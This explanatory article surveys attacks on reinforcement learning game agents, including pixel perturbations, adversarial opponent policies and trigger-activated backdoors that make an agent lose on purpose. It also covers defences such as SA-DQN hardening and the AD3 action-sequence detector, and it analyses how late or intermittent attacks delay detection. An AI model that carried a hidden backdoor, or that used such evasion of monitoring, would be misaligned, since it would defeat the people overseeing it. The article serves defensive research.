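# Defending reinforcement learning agents against manipulation in competitive games

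## How game-playing agents are manipulated, and what counts as losing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. It has produced programs that play Go, chess, StarCraft II and Dota 2 at professional level or above. An agent can still lose a game it would normally win, sometimes in ways that look absurd to a human spectator. An attacker can cause such a loss by altering the agent's input, finding moves that trigger its mistakes, or planting a fault in it during training.

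The Atari game Pong, a simple version of table tennis, illustrates the basic vocabulary. In the Farama Foundation's research version, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. The agent receives a reward of +1 when the ball gets past the computer's paddle and −1 when it gets past its own. The first side to score 21 points wins. One complete game is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. In Pong, the return is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 for a 0–21 loss to 21 for a 21–0 win, and an 18–21 loss gives −3.

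The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action (Pong offers six) from what it observes, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes that rule. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey, write the policy as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Many training methods also estimate a value function, V(s), which is the return to expect from state s onward if the agent keeps to its policy:

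V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | the game stands at s]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. (The returns that researchers report for whole games of Pong leave out this discount.) A related quantity, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards. Some agents compute Q for every action and take the action with the highest value. These agents are fragile because an attacker only has to raise the computed value of a wrong action slightly above that of the right one at the moment the ball arrives.

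### What the attacker controls

The oldest and most studied method is the observation attack, which alters the image the agent receives without changing the game itself. Schott and colleagues point out that a false observation affects the rest of the game only if it changes the agent's action at that step. Attackers usually work under a perturbation bound, ε, the largest change they may make to any one input value on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a bound, they could replace the whole image, which would be effective but easy to notice. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) gave an early demonstration on four Atari games, with agents trained by three different algorithms. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bounded observation attacks as a widely adopted setting and treats them as a model of interference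 with sensors.

An opponent in a real contest seldom has a hand on the other side's sensors. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, made this objection and then showed that the opponent may not need one. A pedestrian cannot repaint the pixels in a car's camera, but a pedestrian can step into view. They trained opponents to beat one particular agent in simulated robot contests, using nothing but legal moves; such an opponent is an adversarial policy. In one contest a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stood up, and it won 86% of games, against 47% for a normal blocker. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the same runner, the runner won 99%. So the blocker was winning through what the runner saw of it, with hardly any blocking involved. The attacker in this setting needs no access to the network's parameters, only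 unlimited practice against a copy of the agent that no longer learns. (Go programs have since fallen to opponents trained in much the same way.)

A backdoor is planted earlier, during training. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is a hidden behaviour that the policy learns from poisoned training and that stays dormant until a trigger appears. The trigger can be a mark in the image or, as *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) showed for two-player games, something the opponent does. The attacker in *BACKDOORL* is a dishonest developer who trains the agent for a customer or offers it for download. The customer can inspect the program's structure but cannot find a fault hidden among the network's parameters. When the opponent triggers the backdoor by standing still for a moment, the agent tries to lose as fast as it can, and most games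 end in roughly 60 to 70 steps. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a defence tested on both sorts of trigger, reports that infected agents typically fail only after at least seven bad actions in a row in Atari games, and ten in the robot contests.

These differences affect what a defence can do. Under an observation attack, it can try to recover the correct picture of the game. Against an adversarial policy, it has no false observation to correct, because what the agent sees is real, such as the blocker lying on the floor. With a backdoor, the observations may also be genuine, and the fault is in the policy that any recovery would normally rely on.

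Surveys tend to classify attacks differently. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort them by the part of the learning system they disturb: the state (including what the agent observes), the reward, the action or the model itself. Most attacks in their review fall under the state. This scheme is useful for cataloguing methods, but less useful for working out what an opponent in a game could do. They list the MARNet backdoor under the state, although it combines a trigger with altered actions and rewards.

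### A better return can still be a defeat

If an attack makes a Pong agent lose 21–0, and a defence then lets it win 18 points before the computer reaches 21, the return rises from −21 to −3 but the agent still loses. A few more points would have won the game, but the reward doesn't reflect their importance because it counts every point equally, whether the score is 0–0 or 20–20.

Averaging hides the result further. A mean return of zero could come from ten games decided by a point or two, or from five easy wins and five heavy losses. The losing rate, the share of games the opponent wins, measures the result directly, and any study of competitive play ought to report it alongside the return.

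A definition of losing also needs a rule for games that nobody wins. When Wang and colleagues triggered their backdoor, the victim's winning rate fell by 17% to 37%, but its losing rate rose by only 4% to 33% because some of its former wins became ties. Games halted early are even harder to classify. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) does not count a game as lost if its detector, AD3, raises an alarm before the game ends. Under that rule, an agent can have a losing rate of zero without winning any games. Whether the rule is fair depends on the game. A casual match can stop without consequence, but a tournament may well treat the player who walks away as the loser.

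A defender can use four kinds of measures. Hardening trains the agent before deployment to try to keep its play good under attack. Detection monitors the game and raises an alarm when something suggests an attack. Halting suspends or abandons the game after an alarm. Recovery restores good actions during play, either while the attack continues or after it stops.

The literature has covered these unevenly. Wu and colleagues recognise five classes of defence: adversarial training, competitive training, robust learning, defensive distillation (training a second network to imitate the first one's graded outputs) and adversarial detection. The first four are forms of hardening, and none of the five is halting. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark paper, divides the field into attacks, defences and evaluation frameworks, which also leaves open what an agent should do immediately after an alarm. Schott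 and colleagues note that detecting and skipping corrupted observations suits settings where the agent need not act on every observation. Pong is a poor fit because the ball keeps moving whether or not the agent does.

### The Pong test bed

Tekgul and Marchal ran one of the few experiments that compare hardening, detection and recovery in a game with a winner. They trained nine agents, one for each pairing of three Atari games with three learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO. The games were Pong, Breakout (knocking out bricks with a ball) and Freeway (crossing a busy road). DQN learns Q and picks the action with the highest value. A2C trains a policy alongside a value function used to evaluate its choices. PPO changes the policy in small steps to keep each version close to the last.

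All nine agents receive the game in the same form. The software converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and scales the brightness from 0 to 1. Four frames make up one state, which is a little over 28,000 numbers. The game runs at 60 frames a second and the agent makes one decision every fourth frame, or about fifteen decisions a second.

Five observation attacks are then meant to worsen those decisions. All of them require white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the agent's network, including its parameters. They differ in how much else they require and in whether they run fast enough to use during play.

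| Attack | What the agent sees | When the attacker computes it | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | A new alteration in every state | During play, about 1.3 milliseconds each time | Rewriting frames already in the agent's memory |
| OSFW | One alteration for the rest of the episode | During play, from the episode's first states, about 5 seconds | Pausing the game, or letting about a hundred states go by |
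| UAP-S | One alteration for all states, with a different part for each of the four frames | Before play | One recorded episode |
| UAP-O | One alteration, identical on every frame | Before play | One recorded episode |
| OSFW(U) | One alteration for all states, made by OSFW's method but reusable in any episode | Before play | One recorded episode |

The times in the table are for the DQN agent on Pong. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, comes from image classification and is the strongest of the five attacks in most of the comparisons. However, it requires the attacker to write to the agent's memory, which is a demanding assumption. As Tekgul and Marchal remark, an attacker with that power could corrupt the memory directly instead of computing a careful alteration. UAP-S, UAP-O and OSFW(U) are universal perturbations. Each is a fixed alteration, prepared in advance, that misleads the agent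 in almost any state. Adding it takes about 0.03 milliseconds, and roughly 16 milliseconds are available between frames. Defenders should worry most about these three attacks, because they need neither a pause nor a change to the agent's memory.

Tekgul and Marchal first compared the attacks with ε between 0 and 0.01, then raised it to 0.02 and 0.05 to test defences against stronger attacks. Each reported figure is an average over ten episodes. An ε of 0.01 is tiny, about two and a half steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels. At that setting, the undefended DQN agent, which won every game of Pong 21–0 when not attacked, lost all ten games under each of the five attacks. Its return fell to −21.0 under FGSM, UAP-S and OSFW(U), −20.0 under OSFW and −19.8 under UAP-O, where it scored about one point a game.

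Random noise within the same bound did no significant harm, so the damage comes almost entirely from the pattern of the alteration, not its size. Results on the other games were similar. On Freeway, the DQN agent's return dropped from 34.0 to between 0 and 4.0, and of the nine agents, only the PPO agent on Freeway kept any real performance at ε = 0.01. But neither Freeway nor Breakout has an opponent who can win, so only Pong can be used to test whether a defence prevents a loss.

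The attacker in the Pong test bed is a third party rather than the opponent, which limits what the test bed can show about competitive play. The computer's paddle plays normally while the attacker tampers with the picture, so the agent misses the ball and the computer scores. A human cheat would presumably do better by tampering only during the rallies that mattered. The Farama Foundation also maintains a two-player Pong, in which each point gives one side +1 and the other −1, and an attacker could control the second paddle. Tekgul and Marchal did not test that arrangement.

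White-box access is also a strong assumption, but it is reasonable for an agent whose parameters anyone can download. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* defends white-box attacks as a way of auditing, since they can expose weaknesses that a less informed attacker would miss. On that view, these attacks are a hard test, and a defence that fails it may still be useful against an attacker who knows less.

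An agent's average return can make a defense look partly effective even when the agent loses most of its games. At ε = 0.02 under FGSM, an agent hardened by a method called SA-MDP averaged −14.6, compared with −19.9 for the undefended agent, but it lost nine of its ten games. The spread of its scores is consistent with nine heavy defeats and one win by about ten points.

With Visual Foresight, a recovery method, the agent averaged a return of 0.7 under UAP-S at ε = 0.01 and reportedly lost no games. These figures are inconsistent, because a win in a finished game of Pong is worth at least +1 and ten wins cannot average 0.7. Either the returns and the losing rates come from separate runs, or some games stopped before either player reached 21 points. Ten games is also a small sample. If the games are independent, an agent that loses one game in four still has about a 6% chance of winning all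 ten. The undefended results are lopsided enough that these problems don't affect them, but a losing rate of 0.0 for a defended agent should be treated with caution.

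## Training an agent to withstand corrupted observations

Hardening is the only one of the four measures in effect from the first rally. When it works, the opponent never builds a lead that the agent has to make up. Researchers first tried the obvious method, attacking the agent while it learns.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training comes from image classification, where developers add altered pictures to the training set and keep the correct labels. In a game, the trainer alters some frames and lets the agent learn from what happens next. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviews the early attempts. One of these raised the return under attack in Pong from −21 to −5, so the agent still lost on average.

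They then ran the method themselves, attacking half of the training frames with ε = 1/255, or one grey level. They tested the hardened agent with projected gradient descent (PGD), which works like FGSM but takes several small steps and keeps the total change within the bound. The agent still scored −21.0 in Pong under this attack. Without an attack, its average return in Pong was 10.1, compared with 21.0 for a normally trained agent. In Freeway, its return was 25.4 without an attack, down from 34.0, and zero under attack.

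Training under attack did more harm to PPO agents in simulated robot tasks. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to hop forward, the normally trained agent scored about 3,168. In tests without attacks, agents trained under attack half the time scored 174, and those trained under attack all the time scored 6.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial training makes learning unstable and often doesn't protect against strong attacks. A likely reason is that a reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data. An image classifier can still learn from altered photographs because their labels remain correct, but an agent under attack misses the ball, so it sees few long rallies and gets little practice at winning them. Universal perturbations pose another problem. Tekgul and Marchal cite earlier work on image classifiers in which an attacker could easily compute a new universal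 perturbation against the retrained network.

### A model of the corrupted game

Zhang and colleagues first described the attack mathematically to give their training method a theoretical basis. The standard model of a reinforcement learning task, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, the probabilities p(s′|s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a discount factor γ. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) adds a set B(s) for each state s, which contains the observations the adversary may substitute for s. In Atari games, B(s) contains every image that differs from the true image by at most ε at each pixel.

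The adversary is a function ν that picks one member of B(s). The agent sees ν(s) and acts on it, but the game continues from the true state s. The adversary chooses by a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. The model therefore excludes an attacker who adapts to earlier play. It also excludes an opponent who uses legal moves, since those change the true state.

If the agent's policy is fixed, finding the strongest adversary is fairly easy. The adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process of its own, in which its actions are false observations and its reward is the agent's loss. The agent's value under that adversary satisfies

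Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

The policy π takes the false state ŝ as input, while the probabilities and rewards depend on the true state s. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any starting guess converges to the correct values.

Finding the best policy is harder, because the adversary changes its choices whenever the policy changes. In an ordinary Markov decision process there is always a policy that is best from every state at once, and it needs neither memory nor randomness. Zhang and colleagues prove that an SA-MDP may have no such policy, even among those that use randomness. Their proof, in an appendix to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, uses a small example with three states and two actions:

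- In state 1, action 1 stays put and earns nothing. Action 2 earns 1 and leads to state 2.
- In states 2 and 3, action 1 earns 1 and leads to the other of the two. Action 2 earns nothing.

With γ = 0.99, the best ordinary policy takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 elsewhere. It earns 1 at every step, for a value of 100. If the adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one, it shows state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3. The agent then takes the wrong action every time and earns zero.

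Corrupted observations don't affect an agent that ignores what it sees and flips a coin to choose its action, and its value is 50 from every state. They also don't affect an agent that always takes action 1, whose value is 100 from states 2 and 3 but zero from state 1, where it stays forever. A policy that was best from every state would have to match both agents, with a value of 100 from states 2 and 3 and at least 50 from state 1. To reach 100, it must take action 1 whatever it sees, since the adversary could show it anything, but then it never leaves state 1 and its value there is zero.

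This result applies only to stationary Markovian policies, which follow a fixed rule based only on the current observation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that policies with memory might do better, and in this example they would. An agent that remembered its last reward could try action 1 and, if it earned nothing, infer that it is in state 1. It could then take action 2 once and return to action 1 from then on. It would earn 100 from state 2 or 3 and 99 from state 1.

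The example also depends on an adversary that can make any state look like any other. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that this is very rare in complex tasks, where the false observation usually calls for the same action as the true one. They prove that if it always does, a best policy under attack exists and is also the best policy without an attacker. This seems to describe Pong well at the bounds in the test bed, because a change of five grey levels can't hide a bright ball or move it across the screen. When an agent fails at ε = 0.02, the picture still contains the information it needs, and the fault is in how the network processes it.

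### Keeping the best action on top

Zhang and colleagues did not try to solve the SA-MDP exactly. They proved a bound on how much value the strongest adversary can take away:

largest loss of value ≤ α × largest distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ)

The distance is total variation, which runs from 0 when two sets of action probabilities are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800, although no value in such a game can fall by more than 200. The bound is therefore nearly useless as a numerical guarantee, but it suggests training the agent to choose the same action under every permitted alteration, because it then loses nothing.

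For DQN, this means keeping the action with the highest Q on top in every permitted image. Training adds a penalty, or regularizer, to DQN's usual objective:

R(θ) = Σₛ max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a\*(s) of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*(s))], −c }

Here θ is the network's parameters, a\*(s) is the action the network picks in the true state, and c is a small positive number. The inner part finds the altered image in which another action comes closest to overtaking a\*(s), or overtakes it by the most.

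Suppose an agent can move up or down and c is 0.1. In the true state, Q is 0.8 for up and 0.5 for down, so a\* is up. In the worst altered image, Q is 0.6 for up and 0.7 for down. The difference, down minus up, is +0.1, so the agent moves the wrong way, and training pushes the penalty down. After more training, the worst image gives 0.76 for up and 0.54 for down. The difference is now −0.22, which is below −c, so the penalty stays at its floor of −0.1 and no longer pushes the margin wider. The penalty also protects whatever action the network currently picks, even if it is a bad one.

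Finding the worst image exactly takes too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues used two substitutes. The first is a PGD search, which may miss the worst case. The second is convex relaxation, which bounds how far the network's outputs can move over all of B(s). These bounds are pessimistic, but they can prove that an action won't change.

The resulting agent, SA-DQN, kept a perfect score of 21.0 in Pong under PGD at 1/255 with either method. With convex relaxation, the calculation also certified every action in the test games, so no attack within that bound could have changed any of them. This is a much stronger result than surviving a list of attacks. Certifying every action is unusual, and in RoadRunner the same method certified fewer than half of them.

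### Results outside the trained bound

Tekgul and Marchal downloaded the published SA-DQN agents, which they label SA-MDP, and tested them against their five attacks. These agents had trained at ε = 1/255, about 0.004, so even the weakest setting in the comparison, 0.01, was about two and a half times their training bound. The agents also take one frame as their state, while the undefended agents take four, so UAP-S and UAP-O become the same attack against them.

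| Game | ε | FGSM | OSFW | UAP-S and UAP-O | OSFW(U) | Losing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.01 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| Pong | 0.02 | −14.6 | −20.5 | −20.6 | −21.0 | 0.9 under FGSM, otherwise 1.0 |
| Pong | 0.05 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −21.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway | 0.01 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | No opponent |
| Freeway | 0.02 | 29.8 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 30.0 | No opponent |
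| Freeway | 0.05 | 21.1 | 20.9 | 21.1 | 21.1 | No opponent |

(The losing rate at 0.05 follows from the returns, since a single win in ten games would lift the average to at least −18.8.)

In Pong, the defence is perfect at 0.01, but at 0.02 the agent does hardly any better than an undefended one. Performance in Freeway declines more gently, and even at 0.05 the hardened agent is far ahead of the undefended one, which scores between 0 and 2.2. But the hardened agent does worse when nobody attacks, with a return of 30 compared with the undefended agent's 34.

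The penalty covers only images within 1/255 of the true one, so it doesn't explain why the protection should last as far as 0.01 or end before 0.02. In the up-and-down example, the margin between the two actions was 0.30 in the true image and 0.22 in the worst image one grey level away. If the margin kept shrinking at that rate, it would be about 0.10 at ε = 0.01 and reach zero near 0.015, and down would be ahead by about 0.11 at 0.02. These numbers are invented, and a real network needn't be linear, but they show how an agent can keep some protection beyond its trained bound and then lose it as ε grows. An attack alters thousands of pixels at once and can make each small change shift the margin in the same direction, so doubling ε can roughly double the attack's effect.

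The scoring in Pong makes the drop steeper. If points are independent, an agent that wins 60% of them wins a race to 21 about nine times in ten, while one that wins 40% wins the race only about one time in ten. A moderate drop in the quality of play can therefore turn most wins into losses.

Tekgul and Marchal note that training with a larger ε, the obvious remedy to try, led to poor performance. This is possibly because the limits from convex relaxation become looser as B(s) grows, so the penalty stays high even for actions that are safe. The agent may also learn to satisfy the penalty by ignoring the picture, like the agent in the three-state example that always takes action 1. Training favors this solution more as it gives more weight to keeping the action unchanged. SA-DQN's lower clean score in Freeway may be a mild case of this.

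### Newer training methods

Li and colleagues compared SA-DQN with three other methods for making DQN more robust, all at the same training bound of 1/255. RADIAL, from 2021, builds an adversarial loss from the calculated limits on the network's outputs. WocaR, from 2022, also trains on an estimate of the agent's worst-case value. The third is their own method, CAR-DQN.

Ordinary DQN training reduces the average gap between Q(s, a) and its target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Li and colleagues prove that this average can be tiny even when every ordinary state is close to one with a badly wrong value, and attackers look for those nearby states. CAR-DQN therefore trains on the largest gap within B(s) and gives the worst examples in each batch the most weight.

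The agents were tested over 50 games against PGD and MinBest, an attack that lowers the probability of the agent's best action. The strongest attack setting was 5/255, just under 0.02. The Pong returns below are for the versions that use convex relaxation.

| Agent | Actions certified at 1/255 | PGD at 3/255 | PGD at 5/255 | MinBest at 3/255 | MinBest at 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended DQN | 0% | −21.0 | −20.8 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
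| SA-DQN | 100% | 21.0 | −19.6 | 21.0 | −9.5 |
| RADIAL | 89.8% | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 4.9 |
| WocaR | 97.9% | 20.5 | 20.6 | 20.7 | 20.9 |
| CAR-DQN | 98.6% | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

SA-DQN also collapses at about 0.02 here, under different attacks from those in the test bed. CAR-DQN wins every game 21–0 at the same setting, so better training has moved the point of failure in Pong without raising the training bound. Much of that progress predates 2025, since WocaR also holds up almost perfectly. The certificates are a poor guide to these results, because SA-DQN has the best certificate inside the trained bound but the worst results outside it.

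It is still unknown how far the point of failure has moved. Li and colleagues did not test at 0.05, where SA-DQN lost every game in the test bed, or use universal perturbations. In principle, an agent that survives the worst alteration of each state must also survive any fixed alteration of the same size, but PGD and MinBest only approximate the worst alteration. RADIAL kept a perfect score under one and fell to 4.9 under the other, and in the test bed SA-DQN won a game against FGSM but none against the universal perturbations. Li and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis in which SA-DQN and RADIAL agents remained vulnerable to alterations that did not depend on their policies.

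The method used to find the worst image also matters a great deal. When Li and colleagues trained CAR-DQN on Pong with a PGD search, its return under PGD was 16.8 at 3/255 and −21.0 at 5/255. SA-DQN trained with a PGD search had already fallen to −19.4 at 3/255. Results in Pong may not carry over to harder games. In RoadRunner, the convex version of CAR-DQN dropped from about 49,400 points without an attack to 15,600 under PGD at 5/255, while RADIAL scored about 23,200 under the same attack.

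Another line of work returns to adversarial training but uses a stronger adversary. Finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, so a second agent can learn to be that adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) proposes training the two agents alternately, holding one fixed while the other learns. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, combines this with the SA penalty and sets the bound at 8/255, about 0.03, for CarRacing, a driving game played from images. That is eight times the bound used for the Pong agents, so researchers now attempt training at larger values. However, CarRacing has no opponent, and training at this bound does not show that the agent plays well under an attack of that size.

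The question also remains open for Pong with ensembles, which combine several defences. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) leaves a DQN driving agent unchanged and cleans its observations with three filters. One adds random noise, one rebuilds the observation with a network trained on clean examples, and one keeps only the observation's main patterns of variation. The agent acts on the average of the three results.

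On a simulated highway, FGSM cut the average reward from 30.6 to 5.9 and raised the collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50. No single filter brought the reward above 7.2, but averaging all three raised it to 18.4 and lowered the collision rate to 0.09. In a simpler merging task, this ensemble restored the reward to 11.5, compared with 11.9 without an attack.

Each observation in these tasks has only 25 numbers, far fewer than an Atari frame, and Mohan and colleagues tested only one attack, FGSM. They calculated it against the driving policy alone, without the filters. An attacker who knew about the filters could include them in the calculation, and the ensemble might then recover much less.

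## Detecting an attack while the game is running

A hardened agent can still face an attack stronger than the one it trained for, and the defender then needs to detect it before the game ends. A detector doesn't improve the agent's play, so it helps only if it raises the alarm early enough for the defender to act and rarely raises it in fair games.

A game-level detector, such as the Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD3), uses evidence from hundreds of steps to detect whether the game as a whole is under attack. A step-level detector, such as the one in *PolicyGuard*, scores each decision separately, so it can react much sooner but has far less evidence for each score.

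### Monitoring the sequence of actions

AD3 ignores the picture and uses only the agent's actions. A trained agent has habits, such as continuing to move up after it has started moving up. Tekgul and Marchal observed that the probability of each action, given the previous one, stays much the same from one clean game to the next, and that attacks disrupt this pattern. AD3 works in four stages:

1. The agent plays k₁ games in a safe environment. AD3 counts how often each action follows each other action and turns the counts into a table of probabilities.
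2. The agent plays k₂ more clean games. At each step, AD3 measures how far the table for the game so far diverges from the learned one. The alarm threshold is the pth percentile of these measurements.
3. In a real game, AD3 builds a new table as play goes on, but makes no comparison during the first t₁ steps.
4. After that, it compares the two tables at every step. It raises the alarm if the divergence exceeds the threshold for enough of a window of t₂ steps.

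For Pong, k₁ is 12, k₂ is 24, t₁ is 400 and t₂ is 200. The percentile p is 100, so the threshold is the highest divergence after the opening steps in any of the 24 games.

The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) ln[P(a)/Q(a)]

It is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose an agent has only two actions. After moving up, it moved up again 80% of the time in clean games and moved down 20% of the time. In the current game, the figures are 40% and 60%. The divergence of the current game from the learned probabilities is

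0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) = −0.277 + 0.659 ≈ 0.38 nats

The order matters, because swapping the two sets of probabilities gives 0.33 nats. Tekgul and Marchal describe a divergence "between" the learned and current probabilities without giving a formula, so either order is possible. Both orders need a correction for zero probabilities, which can make the result infinite. In the order used above, this happens when the current game contains a pair of actions that never occurred in the 12 clean games. In the other order, it happens when the current game hasn't yet produced a familiar pair, which is common early on. An agent with more actions has one such comparison for each preceding action, and AD3 has to combine them, perhaps weighting each by how often that action occurs.

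The last parameter, r, is ambiguous too. The alarm sounds if the divergence exceeds the threshold "by r% or more" during the window, and r is 0.9 in Pong. Read literally, this would require an excess of only 0.9%, making the parameter almost pointless. More likely, r is the fraction of steps in the window at which the divergence must exceed the threshold, which means 180 of 200 steps.

On that reading, the earliest possible alarm in Pong comes at step 580, roughly 39 seconds into the game, even if the attack began with the first frame.

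AD3 needs the long opening because a table built from only a few steps is unreliable. Pong's six actions give a table of 36 probabilities, and 30 of them can vary freely because each row must add up to 1. As a rule of thumb, chance alone produces a divergence of about 30/(2n) nats after n steps. That is 0.25 nats after 60 steps, not much less than the large shift in the example, and about 0.04 after 400. The figures are lower for an agent that rarely uses some of its actions, but the divergence still starts high and settles slowly.

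### Where AD3 succeeds and fails

Tekgul and Marchal tested AD3 at ε = 0.01 over ten games for each combination of game, agent and attack. They reported precision, the share of alarms that came from attacked games, and recall, the share of attacked games that raised an alarm.

| Game | Agent | t₁ | t₂ | Precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN, A2C and PPO | 400 | 200 | 1.0 and 1.0 under every attack |
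| Freeway | DQN | 400 | 200 | Recall 0.8 under FGSM, otherwise perfect |
| Freeway | A2C | 400 | 200 | 1.0 and 1.0 under every attack |
| Freeway | PPO | 200 | 200 | Recall 0.5 under OSFW and 0.6 under OSFW(U), otherwise perfect |
| Breakout | DQN | 60 | 40 | 0.2 and 0.2 under OSFW(U), otherwise 0.7 and 1.0 |
| Breakout | A2C | 60 | 40 | Recall 0.8 under UAP-S, otherwise perfect |
| Breakout | PPO | 60 | 40 | Perfect under FGSM, otherwise 0.8 and 1.0 |

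In Pong, AD3 detected the attack in all 150 attacked games across the three agents. Assuming the games are independent, this result would be unlikely if AD3 missed more than about 2% of attacks. In Freeway, AD3 missed some attacks on the PPO agent, but these misses seem fairly harmless. In some games, OSFW(U) changed only 20% to 30% of the agent's actions, which left AD3 little to detect, and the agent still scored well.

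Tekgul and Marchal attribute all the low recall scores to attacks that changed few actions, but that doesn't explain every miss. FGSM cut the DQN agent's return in Freeway to zero in all ten games, and AD3 still missed it in two games out of ten. An attack can evidently ruin the result without changing the sequence of actions much.

Breakout is harder because an attacked agent loses quickly, sometimes after 112 steps. That is too soon for AD3 to wait 400 steps, so Tekgul and Marchal cut the opening to 60 steps and the window to 40. If the whole window has to pass before an alarm, only 12 steps remain in the shortest games. The table of probabilities is also still changing at that point, which causes false alarms. AD3 detected every attack (a recall of 1.0), but its precision was 0.7, or about four false alarms for every ten correct ones. Results were much better for the A2C agent with the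 same short opening, possibly because its pattern of actions settles faster.

OSFW(U) caused the worst result by combining both problems. It changed only 20% to 30% of the actions, but this was enough to damage play, and the games ended before AD3 had gathered enough evidence. (The results table lists this case under the DQN agent, but the discussion attributes it to PPO.) In their slides, Tekgul and Marchal call AD3 ineffective in Breakout. Shelly Wang, one of AD3's designers, likewise reports in the thesis *Security and Ownership Verification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that AD3 works best in Pong and less reliably in the other two games.

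The perfect scores in Pong also come from favourable conditions. Tekgul and Marchal searched for the settings that gave the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and describe no separate set of games for the final test. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tune the detector this way. The attacks were far stronger than they needed to be. At ε = 0.01 they made the agent lose Pong games by about 20 points, though an attacker only needs it to lose 21–20. UAP-S reduced returns by more than half at ε = 0.004, and AD3's precision and recall at that level are unknown.

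Precision also depends on how common attacks are. With p = 100, the next clean game has about a 4% chance of exceeding the threshold at some point, since any one of 25 similar games is equally likely to contain the highest divergence. The window should make false alarms rarer than this. But even if only 1% of clean games raised one, a tournament where one game in a thousand is under attack would have about ten false alarms for each real one. That might be acceptable if an alarm only prompts someone to look at the game, but not if it means forfeiting.

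A change of opponent could also cause false alarms. AD3's clean games in Pong are all against the same computer paddle, which makes the agent's habits easy for the detector to learn. A human who plays fairly but in an unfamiliar style might change those habits as much as an attack does.

### Late and occasional attacks

Tekgul and Marchal designed AD3 for attacks that continue throughout the game. An attack that begins late is harder to detect, because AD3 calculates its table from the whole game so far, including the clean steps before the attack. In the two-action example, with a threshold of 0.05 nats, if the attack starts after 1,000 clean steps, the divergence passes the threshold only after about 510 attacked steps. Waiting for 180 steps above the threshold brings the delay to about 690 steps, or 46 seconds. If the attack starts after 2,000 clean steps, the delay is about 1,200 steps.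 Calculating the table from recent steps alone would shorten the delay, but the table would be noisier because it would be based on fewer actions.

An attacker can also tamper with only some of the steps. Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge that this could evade AD3 but point out that it makes the attack less effective. Whether that protects the agent depends on how much damage the attacker can do before AD3 raises an alarm.

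If a detector may raise one false alarm every N steps on average, and the attack produces a divergence of D nats per step from clean play, a standard result in statistics gives a rough estimate of the shortest possible average delay, about ln(N)/D steps. As in the example, D is calculated with the current game first. The formula assumes that steps are independent and that the detector's designer knows how the attack changes the probabilities, so a real detector would be slower. The figures below apply the formula to the two-action example, with one false alarm every 10,000 steps, or about eleven minutes of Pong.

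| Share of steps attacked | Current probabilities | Divergence (nats) | Shortest average delay (steps) | Attacked steps before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.382 | 24 | 24 |
| 50% | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.105 | 88 | 44 |
| 25% | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.028 | 327 | 82 |
| 10% | 0.76 and 0.24 | 0.005 | 1,930 | 193 |

A good detector could in principle catch a constant attack in under two seconds, much faster than the 39 seconds AD3 takes. But if the attacker halves the share of attacked steps, detection takes nearly four times as long. The attacker then does less damage per minute but more in total before the alarm. This could be worthwhile in Pong, because most steps don't affect who wins the point and a few mistakes as the ball arrives are enough to lose it.

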